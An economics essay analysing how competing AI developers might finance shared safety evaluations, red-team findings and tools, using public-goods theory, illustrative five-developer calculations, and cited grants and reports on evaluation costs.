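# Paying for shared AI safety evaluation: impure public goods, exclusion and competing developers

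## What developers could share, and what kind of good it is

Developers, the companies that train and deploy advanced general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and for gaps in their safeguards. Much of what they need for this testing, such as test questions, information about known weaknesses and monitoring software, would be equally useful to all of them. One developer could pay for it and the rest could use it at almost no extra cost. Economists have studied such goods since the 1950s and expect markets to supply too little of them, because each beneficiary does best when somebody else pays. An old remedy is to withhold the good from those who do not pay. That remedy fits safety work badly, because knowledge spreads once someone publishes it, and because a poorly tested model endangers people who were not party to the deal.

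A suite of hacking tests from Stanford University shows how the cost of building an evaluation compares with the cost of running it. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, recommended a grant of $2,937,000 for a benchmark of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities, led by the computer scientist Percy Liang. Good Ventures' grant record, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, dates the award to July 2024. In May 2025, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Liang co-wrote, presented 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities, each with a cash reward of between $10 and $30,485. An agent has to find, exploit or repair each vulnerability, which makes 120 tasks. The paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy but does not name the grant, so the link between them is an inference, and some of the money may have gone to other work. Running one more agent through all the tasks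 cost between $78 and $862 in model fees, if the paper's figures are totals for each kind of task and can be added together. The most expensive run cost about 0.03% of the grant.

The sum was not unusual. The same call for proposals produced other grants for cybersecurity benchmarks, of $2,077,350 to New York University and $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland. The Stanford group had released an earlier suite, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), free to everyone. The British and American governments used it to test a model before release, and Anthropic used it in the safety report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The acknowledgements in *Cybench* name one funder, Open Philanthropy, and no developer.

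Running a test is not always this cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists prices from 12 cents to about $9,500 for running one AI agent through one benchmark. The highest price is for a test in which the agent must reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, and running it eight times would cost more than $75,000. But each user pays for its own computing, and the test is as useful to the second developer who runs it as it was to the first.

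### Suites, findings and tools

An *evaluation suite* is a set of test items together with the software and scoring rules needed to run them on a model. Universities and developers both write them; OpenAI, for example, built the paper-reproduction test. *Third-party evaluators*, organisations outside the developer that test its models or audit its practices, do much of the specialised work. The same few organisations recur among their clients and contracts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a €9,080,000 tender, in six lots, from the European Commission's AI Office, which assesses the risks of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) reports that a three-year consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One of the consortium's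 partners, SecureBio (2026), had already won a US government contract for biological tests. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office among its clients.

A *red-team finding* is a weakness or dangerous ability that people or programs discover by probing a model. Developers' staff and hired outsiders produce these findings, and the FAR.AI consortium will produce them for the Commission. A finding can be as short as a sentence. It is worth sharing because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards will often work on a rival's.

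Safety tools are programs for testing, monitoring or restraining models. Epoch AI displays its test records with Inspect, a software library that anyone may use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, mentions Petri in its *Progress Report* (2026) as the sort of tool it might use to sample how models behave. Anthropic wrote Petri and released it as open source.

### Where the money goes

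Tests of dangerous abilities take a lot of expert time. For *BountyBench*, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford had to install each system, reproduce a vulnerability from a report that often left out steps, write a working attack and a working repair, and check both. They estimate that each system or task added took up to tens of hours. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a suite on biological capabilities, needed biologists who could program and had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and paid them $200 for each task they finished, just to get a human score for comparison.

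The larger sums come from needing many such hours. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval, OpenAI's suite of tasks from ordinary professions, cost at least $500,000 to assemble. The estimate is based on 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, which comes to about 12,000 hours, or $566,296 at the wages of those occupations.

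Sometimes the expensive part of an evaluation is secret information. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

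Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. This saves little for evaluators looking for danger, because they want to test the newest model on the hardest tasks several times. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Some spending on evaluations is duplicated. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs, because hardly anyone publishes detailed outputs that the next team could reuse.

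Evaluation suites also need upkeep. By early 2026 the strongest models had nearly exhausted METR's recently enlarged set of tasks, and METR needed longer ones. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimated that models would master most benchmarks within months and very good ones within a year or two. Funders therefore have to keep paying for replacements, which a single grant or joining fee will not cover.

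Some safety tests, however, cost little to produce. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents built largely by running AI models against one another, cost $1,224, or $8.16 for each of its 150 finished items. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* reports generating at least 50 items for each of 43 occupations for under $1,000. If every kind of test were this cheap, there would be very little left to finance. But both figures exclude the researchers' time, and the second paper allows that GDPval may still be the better benchmark because of its data quality. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2025 that agents could already do much of the work of adding tasks, and that the hard part was verifying the results. Cheap generation probably removes the financing problem for some suites, but it does less for those that depend on a laboratory biologist's judgement or an unpublished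 flaw.

### Rivalry and exclusion

A good is *non-rivalrous* if one user's use leaves no less for others. Its *excludability* is the share of its value, from 0 to 1, that the supplier can withhold from non-payers. The share that non-payers get anyway, 1 minus excludability, is the *spillover*. Suppose an evaluation suite is worth $1 million to a developer, which could get $700,000 of that value without paying, through published papers and information from former employees. Excludability is then 0.3 and spillover is 0.7. *Free riding* is benefiting from a shared good without paying for it, and spillover makes it attractive.

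A *public good* is non-rivalrous and has zero or near-zero excludability. A *club good* is also non-rivalrous, at least until it becomes crowded, but its members can keep non-members out.

| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-rivalrous** | *Club good*: an unpublished evaluation suite; a red-team finding under a confidentiality agreement; a safety tool available only on its owner's servers | *Public good*: a published suite such as Cybench; a published red-team finding; an open-source safety tool such as Petri |
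| **Rivalrous** | *Private good*: an expert's working hours; time on a computer chip | *Common-pool resource*: a usage quota on which several admitted testers draw |

All three things that developers could share belong in the top row, and each appears there twice. The column depends more on what the owner does with a thing than on what the thing is. The Stanford team weighed the chance that Cybench would help attackers, then published it, which puts it on the right. They reasoned that comparable tools were already public, that regulators needed evidence and that other scientists must be able to check the work. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", which puts them on the left. Epoch AI splits its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, between the two columns by letting outsiders read models'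 answers to only ten public questions. An owner can quickly move a good from left to right, but usually can't move it back.

The bottom row lists the inputs. Axios reports that testers often share one capped connection to an unreleased model, so each query by one team leaves fewer for the others. Sharing a test suite does not relieve that shortage.

Once test items circulate, they or close copies of them may end up in a model's training data. This *contamination* inflates the model's score, so evaluators keep some items, called *held-out items*, secret so that nobody can train on them. For most goods of this type, exclusion is purely a loss that society accepts to get the good made, but keeping test items secret also helps keep the scores accurate.

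### Two meanings of "impure"

Most shared safety work is an *impure public good*, a term economists use in two senses. In the older sense, which goes back to James Buchanan's "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), a good is impure if it is partly excludable or partly rivalrous. Paul Samuelson had sharply distinguished purely private from purely public goods in 1954, and Buchanan studied the goods in between, such as a swimming pool with a membership. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member no longer outweighs the added crowding. A test suite hardly gets crowded, so Buchanan's reason for keeping a club small mostly doesn't apply, although a larger membership does create more ways for secrets to leak.

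Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed the other sense in 1984. They looked at contributions that yield *joint products*, a private benefit and a public one from the same act. Let developer *i* contribute an amount *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. It then receives

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *α q*<sub>*i*</sub>

for itself alone, while all *n* developers enjoy

*Z* = *β* (*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *q*<sub>*n*</sub>).

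*α* and *β* are the amounts of private and public benefit that one unit of contribution produces. When *α* is zero, the good is an ordinary pure public good. When *α* is above zero, a developer has a reason to contribute even if others would supply plenty of *Z*, because it gets the private benefit *x* only by contributing. If the private benefit is worth more when the public one is plentiful, the developer may contribute more as others do, whereas the pure case predicts that it will contribute less.

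A developer that helps build a suite learns about its own model's faults early, trains its staff and gets a say in what the suite measures. None of these benefits requires excluding anyone. Only this second sense can apply to Petri, because Anthropic gave the tool to everyone and excludability is therefore close to zero. Any return to the company came from writing and using the tool, or from the credit for releasing it, though Anthropic may also have simply thought the release was right. A secret suite that a host runs for a fee fits Buchanan's sense, and its customers need to contribute only money.

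A developer will pay for shared safety work when what it would lose through exclusion if it stayed out, plus what it would gain from joint products if it joined, exceeds its share of the cost. A fee schedule that ignored joint products would therefore overstate how much exclusion is needed, possibly by a lot.

### The label "global public good"

Many researchers and several international bodies describe AI safety more simply, as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment with Oxford's Martin School among the partners, examines that label most carefully. It makes the standard case that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit, so each actor has reason to rely on the others and too little is invested overall. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues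 think the label could justify international coordination and public money, and could help identify institutions worth copying from climate and health policy. They also allow for what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do.

Blomquist and colleagues also think the label fits poorly in several places. Computing, research funds and skilled people are both rivalrous and excludable. States may want to keep particular tools to themselves for strategic advantage. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it spreads those capabilities too. The paper lists testing protocols and evaluation frameworks as work that can be cleanly separated from capabilities, but it also lists evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning as entangled with capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues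 worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility dilutes the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems. Their most relevant warning here is that the label could discourage private investment, because companies would be expected to share their advances while still paying for them.

They answer part of this by distinguishing the core good from the tools that help supply it. A world without AI catastrophes is as pure a public good as a stable climate, because nobody can be excluded from it. A test suite is a tool whose owner can charge for access. But restricting access to the tool can undermine the core good. Unlike a cinema that turns away someone without a ticket, an evaluator that turns away a developer may harm people who were never customers, by leaving a dangerous model untested. Their research agenda leaves open whether safety measures can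 have excludable benefits while their failures harm everyone, and which funding mechanisms could deal with free riding.

Possible ways to exclude developers that do not pay include gated access to hosted tests, membership clubs, and licences, such as a licence to use a *certification mark*, a legally protected label that only products passing a stated test may carry. Each withholds something different, so an assessment of each should consider which parts of the work it can withhold and whether the resulting payments cover building and maintaining those parts. It should also count the cost of enforcing exclusion, the loss to developers left out, and the risk their models then pose to everyone else.

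## Why competing developers pay for too little

Withholding safety work from companies that do not pay for it is worthwhile only if those companies would otherwise pay much too little. Economists measure this shortfall by comparing what members of a group spend when each decides alone with what they would spend if they chose well as a group.

Samuelson's 1954 work on public goods supplies the standard for choosing well. Suppose several developers could spend one more dollar on an evaluation suite that they all use. The same improvement helps every one of them, so the group can add up what the extra dollar is worth to each. It should keep spending while that sum is above a dollar and stop when the sum has fallen to a dollar. If *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*G*) is what total spending of *G* is worth to developer *i*, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub>′(*G*) is what the last dollar is worth to it, the best total satisfies

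*v*<sub>1</sub>′(*G*) + … + *v*<sub>*n*</sub>′(*G*) = 1.

*Samuelson's condition* is that the sum of the marginal benefits to all users equals the marginal cost. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive it for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. The flat is the right size when the amounts Cecil and Dorothy would each give up for a little more space add up to the cost of that space.

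A developer deciding alone has no reason to do this sum. It takes the others' payments as given, counts only its own benefit, and stops when *v*<sub>*i*</sub>′(*G*) = 1. If its first dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, it pays nothing. When no developer would change its payment given what the others pay, the group is in a *Nash equilibrium*. Total spending is then too low, because each developer ignores how its payment benefits the others.

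### Five developers: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. Five developers pool their spending on evaluations. If they spend *G* million dollars in total, the work is worth 20·ln(1 + *G*) million dollars to each of them. The natural logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the first million dollars is worth about $13.9 million to each developer and the hundredth about $0.2 million. The last dollar spent is worth 20/(1 + *G*) dollars to each.

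A developer deciding alone wants total spending, *G*, to rise until 20/(1 + *G*) = 1, which gives a total of 19. The last dollar is worth five times as much to the five developers together, so their best total solves 100/(1 + *G*) = 1, which gives 99. People outside the industry also gain when developers test their models well. If the public's gain is 100·ln(1 + *G*), the condition becomes 200/(1 + *G*) = 1 and the best total is 199, more than ten times what developers spend voluntarily.

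All five developers would gain if their total spending rose from $19 million to $99 million. With equal shares, each pays $3.8 million at the lower total and ends up $56.1 million ahead; at the higher total, each pays $19.8 million and ends up $72.3 million ahead. But if four pay their share of the higher total and the fifth pays nothing, the pool still holds $79.2 million, which buys work worth $87.7 million to the fifth. That developer saves $19.8 million and loses only $4.4 million of value, so it is $15.4 million better off not paying. All five have this incentive, so goodwill alone can sustain an agreement to spend $99 million only if it is worth more than $15.4 million to each of them.

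Competition reduces voluntary contributions further. Suppose each developer loses $0.10 for every dollar that a rival gains from the shared work, perhaps because the rival can release its next model sooner. A dollar added to the pool is worth 20/(1 + *G*) to each of the five developers, including the one that pays it. The four rivals' gains cost the payer 4 × 0.10 × 20/(1 + *G*), so its net benefit is 12/(1 + *G*), and the voluntary total falls to 11. If the loss reaches about 24 cents per dollar, nobody contributes. Rivalry also lowers the total that would maximise the five companies' joint profit, from 99 to 59, because part of what each gains comes from the others' sales. It need not lower the best total for society, since customers may receive the profit that the companies lose to competition.

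Joint products, by contrast, increase giving. Suppose there is no rivalry, but a developer gets back $0.40 in private benefits from each dollar it gives, through trained staff or early knowledge of its own model's faults. Each dollar given then has a net cost of $0.60, so the developer keeps giving until 20/(1 + *G*) = 0.6, and the total rises to about 32. With both rivalry and private benefits, the condition is 12/(1 + *G*) = 0.6, which brings the total back to 19.

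| Assumptions | Condition | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, with rivalry | 12/(1 + *G*) = 1 | 11 |
| Voluntary | 20/(1 + *G*) = 1 | 19 |
| Voluntary, with rivalry and joint products | 12/(1 + *G*) = 0.6 | 19 |
| Voluntary, with joint products | 20/(1 + *G*) = 0.6 | about 32 |
| Best for the five, without rivalry or joint products | 100/(1 + *G*) = 1 | 99 |
| Best if the public's gain counts too | 200/(1 + *G*) = 1 | 199 |

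The example leaves out fees and exclusion, and it treats a suite as permanent, although benchmarks lose their value as models master them.

### What joint products change

The rise from 19 to 32 slightly overstates how much joint products help. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, proposed measuring underpayment by dividing the voluntary amount by the best amount. (They preferred "easy riding" to "free riding" because most people who underpay do pay something.) Without joint products, the ratio for the five developers is 19/99, or 0.19. With them, the best total for the five also rises, to about 166, because the work costs everyone less. The ratio is then 0.195. The developers do more testing, but they still fall short of their best total by almost the same proportion.

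That follows from assuming a flat 40 cents, whatever the others do. Cornes and Sandler were more interested in *complements*, where the private benefit is worth more when the public one is plentiful. For example, a developer's in-house testing experience may be worth more when there are many good shared tests to run. If that effect is strong enough, underpayment can shrink as the group grows. In the plain version of the example, underpayment grows with the group, since a sixth developer would leave the voluntary total at 19 while raising the best total for the group to 119.

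Cornes and Sandler's evidence for complements comes from NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protects every member at once, so in theory an ally would cut its defence budget when the others raised theirs. A new doctrine, which they date to 1973, called for fighting the first stages of a war with conventional forces before any use of nuclear weapons. Conventional forces mostly protect the country that has them, and the doctrine made them more useful in combination with the shared deterrent. Allies should therefore have become less inclined to cut their budgets when others spent more. Sandler and James Murdoch tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support. NATO is a reasonable precedent for developers that both compete and depend on one another, though its members had a common enemy.

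Adding a private benefit can also backfire. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) shows that offering products that bundle a private good with an environmental one can improve or worsen the environment. It can worsen the environment if, for example, people buy the bundle and stop donating. Likewise, a developer that buys commercial testing that includes a small contribution to shared research might cut a larger contribution it used to make directly.

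### Large payers and transfers

The five developers are already what Olson called a privileged group. Any one of them would spend $19 million even if the others spent nothing, because beyond that amount each extra dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit. The total is the same whether one developer pays $19 million or all five pay $3.8 million each. A privileged group therefore gets some of the good, but it can still get far too little.

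Unequal stakes help more. Suppose one developer values the work at 40·ln(1 + *G*) and the other four at 15·ln(1 + *G*) each, so their combined value is the same as before. The first developer then pays for 39 and the others pay nothing. This doubles the total without any agreement, but leaves it 60 short of the best amount for the group.

Several members together can also act as the large one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a small subgroup may gain from supplying a good to everybody even if only its own members pay, but that the subgroup then faces its own collective action problem. Three of the five developers could commit to spending 59 between them. Each would end up $62.2 million ahead, compared with $56.1 million when all five decide alone. The two outsiders would stop paying and end up $81.9 million ahead, so each of the three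 would rather be an outsider.

Moving money to the developers most willing to spend it on safety often does not increase the total spent. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) that a small transfer among people who all contribute to a public good leaves total contributions unchanged. Suppose two developers each put $3.8 million into a suite, and $2 million moves from the second developer's budget to the first's. The first contributes $2 million more, the second contributes $2 million less, and both have as much left for other purposes as before.

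Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. A contributor cares about the total *G* and about what it has left to spend on itself. Its choice therefore depends on its own budget *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and the others' contributions *G*<sub>−*i*</sub> only through their sum: losing a dollar while somebody else gives a dollar more leaves its options as they were. Each contributor's preferred total is then a rising function *f*<sub>*i*</sub> of *w*<sub>*i*</sub> + *G*<sub>−*i*</sub>. Inverting that function for each of the *k* contributors and adding up gives

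(*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>) + (*k* − 1)*G* = *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*G*) + … + *f*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*G*).

The equation depends only on the sum of individual budgets, so a transfer cannot change the *G* that solves it. The proof requires that no one lose more than they were contributing and that the same people contribute before and after the transfer. The result does not hold for larger transfers or for transfers from non-contributors to contributors. Faias and colleagues describe a case in which two non-contributors each give a dollar to the only contributor, and all three end up better off because the contributor spends enough of the two dollars on the shared good.

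Grants can run into a similar problem. If a foundation puts $10 million into the five developers' pool, the developers cut their combined payments from $19 million to $9 million, and the total stays at $19 million. The foundation has to give more than $19 million before it increases the total. This result follows from the example's assumption that a developer's valuation does not depend on its budget. In a more detailed model of the developers, some of the grant would add to the total.

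The transfer result fails with joint products because it requires another developer's contribution to be a perfect substitute for one's own, and a developer's staff don't gain experience from a rival's spending. If a developer loses $2 million and cuts its contribution by that amount while a rival contributes $2 million more, the suite is the same as before but the developer has less experience in building it. It will therefore cut its contribution by less than $2 million. Developers also cut their contributions by less than the full amount of a grant, provided that the private benefit has diminishing returns. If a developer that contributes *g* million gets a private benefit of 2·ln(1 + *g*) million instead of the flat 40 cents, the five developers spend $27.8 million without a grant. A grant of $10 million raises total spending to $31.3 million, an increase of about a third of the grant.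 *The purity of impure public goods* (Brumme, Buchholz and Rübbelke, 2023) converts the model with joint products into one without them to explain where the transfer result fails.

Faias and colleagues report a result of James Andreoni's about charity, in which people care both about the cause and about having given. Moving income from one person to another raises total giving only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two. By the same reasoning, a budget would do more good with a developer that wants the tests to exist than with one that mainly wants practice writing them.

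### Do developers decide alone?

The calculations so far assume that each developer takes the others' payments as fixed. A handful of companies that watch one another closely may not do this. If each expected an extra dollar of its own to draw 50 cents from the rest, the voluntary total would rise from 19 to 29. If each assumed that the other four would match its payment exactly, the total would be 99, the best for the group. Cornes and Sandler call this second rule "Kantian" and suggest that small groups might be more likely to follow it.

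Faias and colleagues find this approach unconvincing because theorists can get almost any total by choosing the right expectations. They prefer to revise the assumptions about what contributors want or which social rules they follow. One such rule is reciprocity, under which members feel obliged to match what others give. Robert Sugden showed that reciprocity leads to an efficient outcome if everyone agrees on what each member ought to contribute. Developers of very different sizes, with different views of the danger, probably would not agree on that.

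A binding promise works better than an expectation. If every developer promised to pay a fifth of whatever any of them spent on shared evaluations, an extra dollar of work would cost each one 20 cents, and each would want a total of 99. Hal Varian proved a version of this for two contributors who subsidise each other. The arrangement doesn't require excluding anyone, but it does require someone to enforce the promise.

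### How much of an edge does safety give?

People in the field dispute most directly the assumption that a developer loses 10 cents for every dollar a rival gains. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, write that certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" while serving a common interest. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Their candidates for cooperation include some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the view has some standing among these companies. However, Song and colleagues do not measure the competitive edge, so their claim remains an informed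 judgement.

Suppose they are right, and a developer loses nothing when a rival gains. The voluntary total in the example is then 19 instead of 11, and the best total for the five is still 99. Song and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI incident anywhere would damage everyone, which suggests that developers gain when their rivals are safer. If each developer gained 10 cents for every dollar a rival gained, the voluntary total would be 27. Removing the competitive motive for withholding safety work therefore closes only a small part of the gap, because most of the gap comes from each developer ignoring the others' benefit. The claim in *The Singapore Consensus* is a better argument that developers will share existing work than that they will pay for new work.

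The aircraft comparison also leaves out the regulator. Neither Boeing nor Airbus can sell an airliner without a certificate of airworthiness, so neither can undercut the other by skipping the safety work.

Competition can even raise safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately, each firm adds safety training of its own, and the firms compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firm money. A firm's protection depends on

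*k*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*n* + 1)<sup>*ρ*</sup>,

where *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount of its own safety data, *n* is the provider's, and *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data transfer to the firm's particular task. Every firm benefits from *n*, but only firm *i* benefits from *k*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Tsoy finds that the firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, a cost saving is worth (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as much to the firm as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and *γ* at 0.5, the ratio is 2.3.

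A more competitive market does not always invest more, however. Adding firms shrinks each one's profits, and with them the amount of safety training that a firm finds worthwhile. As products become more alike, that amount first falls and then rises. The comparison also doesn't show that firms invest more in safety than is best for society, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

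The provider, by contrast, does less training than would be best for the industry as long as the firms still do some of their own. Its training helps every firm, but in each negotiation it captures only part of what the training is worth. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and if *ρ* is 0.5, it does about a quarter of the best amount. Tsoy notes that the firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but can't do so through one-to-one negotiations over fees.

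A shared evaluation suite resembles the provider's training because everyone benefits from it. Private safety work, such as a filter fitted to one company's own model, resembles the firms' training. In both Tsoy's model and the five-developer example, rivals lose when a competitor improves. This gives each developer a reason to spend more on improvements it keeps to itself and less on those its rivals share. Competing developers may therefore fund their own safety teams generously but contribute little to the common pool.

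Tsoy's model is only indirect evidence for this. Its competitors are firms that use a language model, and the main analysis has a single provider, so it does not cover rivalry between providers, which is the kind that matters for shared evaluations. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lesser harms, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot misleads them, but it is much less clear that a developer would bear most of the harm if somebody used its model to build a weapon.

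### What developers gain from outside findings

If each developer benefited from shared testing as much as the example assumes, developers should often act on what outside testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic check so far. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

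That leaves 25 findings with a documented response. Companies surely acted on more, because a developer that quietly repaired a fault counts as not having responded. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing a repair shows attackers where the weakness was. But if customers rewarded companies for acting on outside findings, companies would advertise it. Few do, which suggests that responding does little for a company's reputation.

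The public's benefit looks doubtful too. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. People outside the industry gain from an evaluation mainly when it leads someone to change or restrict a model. If that seldom happens, 100·ln(1 + *G*) overstates what the public gets from evaluations as developers and governments now use them.

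Halving the private value in the example, from 20 to 10, cuts the voluntary total to 9 and the best total for the five developers to 49. The public's gain is unchanged, so the best total overall falls only to 149. A low private value would therefore weaken the case for developers funding evaluations among themselves more than it would weaken the case for doing the evaluations. It would also make exclusion less effective, because a company will not pay to keep access to findings it does not use.

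Developers' publications suggest that they want credibility from outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, lists confidence in safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise as benefits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Both put credibility first, and a developer can gain it even from a test that finds nothing to repair. Companies seem to want more outside testing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remained about the science and the evaluators'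 independence.

Developers still do most testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations. There were few outside evaluators, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. This fits the expectation that companies prefer safety work they control, although a developer may run a test that someone else built, as Anthropic did with Cybench.

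Credibility and lower insurance premiums are private benefits, like the 40 cents in the example, but a developer can get them by having its model tested, without helping to build the test. A developer that values either one has a reason to pay an evaluator for a report on its own model, but can still leave others to pay for writing the test items.

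## How much exclusion is enough, and what it costs

A developer can leave others to pay for test items only if it still gets most of the items' value. The five developers in the illustrative example could make free-riding harder by pooling their money and withholding the results from any developer that does not pay. Some of the value would still reach developers that do not pay, but in the example exclusion can work even when much of it does, under some generous assumptions. Excluding a developer also has drawbacks.

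### The joining condition

Write *e* for excludability, *V*(*G*) for what a pool of *G* million dollars is worth to a developer, and *f* for the fee. A developer that pays ends up with *V*(*G*) − *f*. One that refuses pays nothing and keeps the spillover, (1 − *e*)*V*(*G*). Paying is at least as good as refusing when

*e* · *V*(*G*) ≥ *f*.

In other words, a developer pays when exclusion would cost it at least as much as the fee.

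This first calculation ignores losses to rivals. The best total spending for the five developers is $99 million, which makes an equal fee $19.8 million. At that level, the work is worth 20·ln(100), or $92.1 million, to each developer. Excludability must therefore be at least 19.8/92.1, or about 0.22. At 0.22, a developer that didn't pay would still get 78% of the value for free, but each of the five would do better by paying.

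The figure is this low because a developer that refuses the fee loses part of the value of all 99 million in the pool, including the first few million, which are worth the most. Paying the fee can therefore be worthwhile even though no developer would add the ninety-ninth million voluntarily.

This calculation keeps the pool at $99 million regardless of who pays. If one developer's refusal shrinks the pool to $79.2 million, that developer gains less by staying out. It then compares $72.3 million from joining with (1 − *e*) × $87.7 million from staying out, so excludability of about 0.18 is enough to make joining worthwhile. The table repeats both calculations for a smaller pool and for $199 million, the best total when the public's gain is counted. Excludability is rounded up.

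| Total, $ million | Equal fee, $ million | Value to each, $ million | Minimum *e* if the pool keeps its size | Minimum *e* if the pool loses one fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 78.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 99 | 19.8 | 92.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 199 | 39.8 | 106.0 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Fees could therefore finance even the largest of these pools if exclusion were effective enough. But the developers would have no reason to choose that pool, because each developer's net gain is $72.3 million at a total of 99 and only $66.2 million at 199.

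Joint products reduce the excludability required. If a developer gets back 40 cents for each dollar it pays, the net cost of the $19.8 million fee is $11.9 million, and excludability of 0.13 is enough. If the work is instead worth half as much to each developer, as the scarcity of documented responses to outside findings might suggest, a pool of $99 million requires a higher excludability of 0.43.

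An excluded developer could also write its own tests, but in the example this option makes no difference at the minimum excludability of 0.22. At that level, the leaked value equals that of a free pool of about $35 million, and no developer in the example spends its own money once the total exceeds $19 million. The outsider starts writing its own tests only when excludability exceeds 0.35. Even if nothing leaked, it would end up $40.9 million ahead on its own, compared with $72.3 million if it joined.

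### What the condition takes for granted

Developers have to judge what the work is worth to them before they have seen it. Cox, in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, studied an excludable good whose value is uncertain and about which each contributor has only limited private information. Other people's willingness to pay is then evidence that the good is valuable. People who overlook this contribute too little even when they have no incentive to free ride, and the subjects in Cox's laboratory experiment did contribute less than the theory predicted. A developer unsure whether a planned evaluation suite will find anything might likewise refuse a fee that, in hindsight, it would have been glad to pay.

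The threat to exclude must also be credible. Once the suite exists, letting in a latecomer costs nothing, so the four payers would gain by accepting $5 million from the fifth developer, even though its full share was $19.8 million. If all five foresee this, each will wait for the others to pay first. Whoever runs the pool therefore has to commit in advance to refusing late discounts, even though each refusal means losing revenue.

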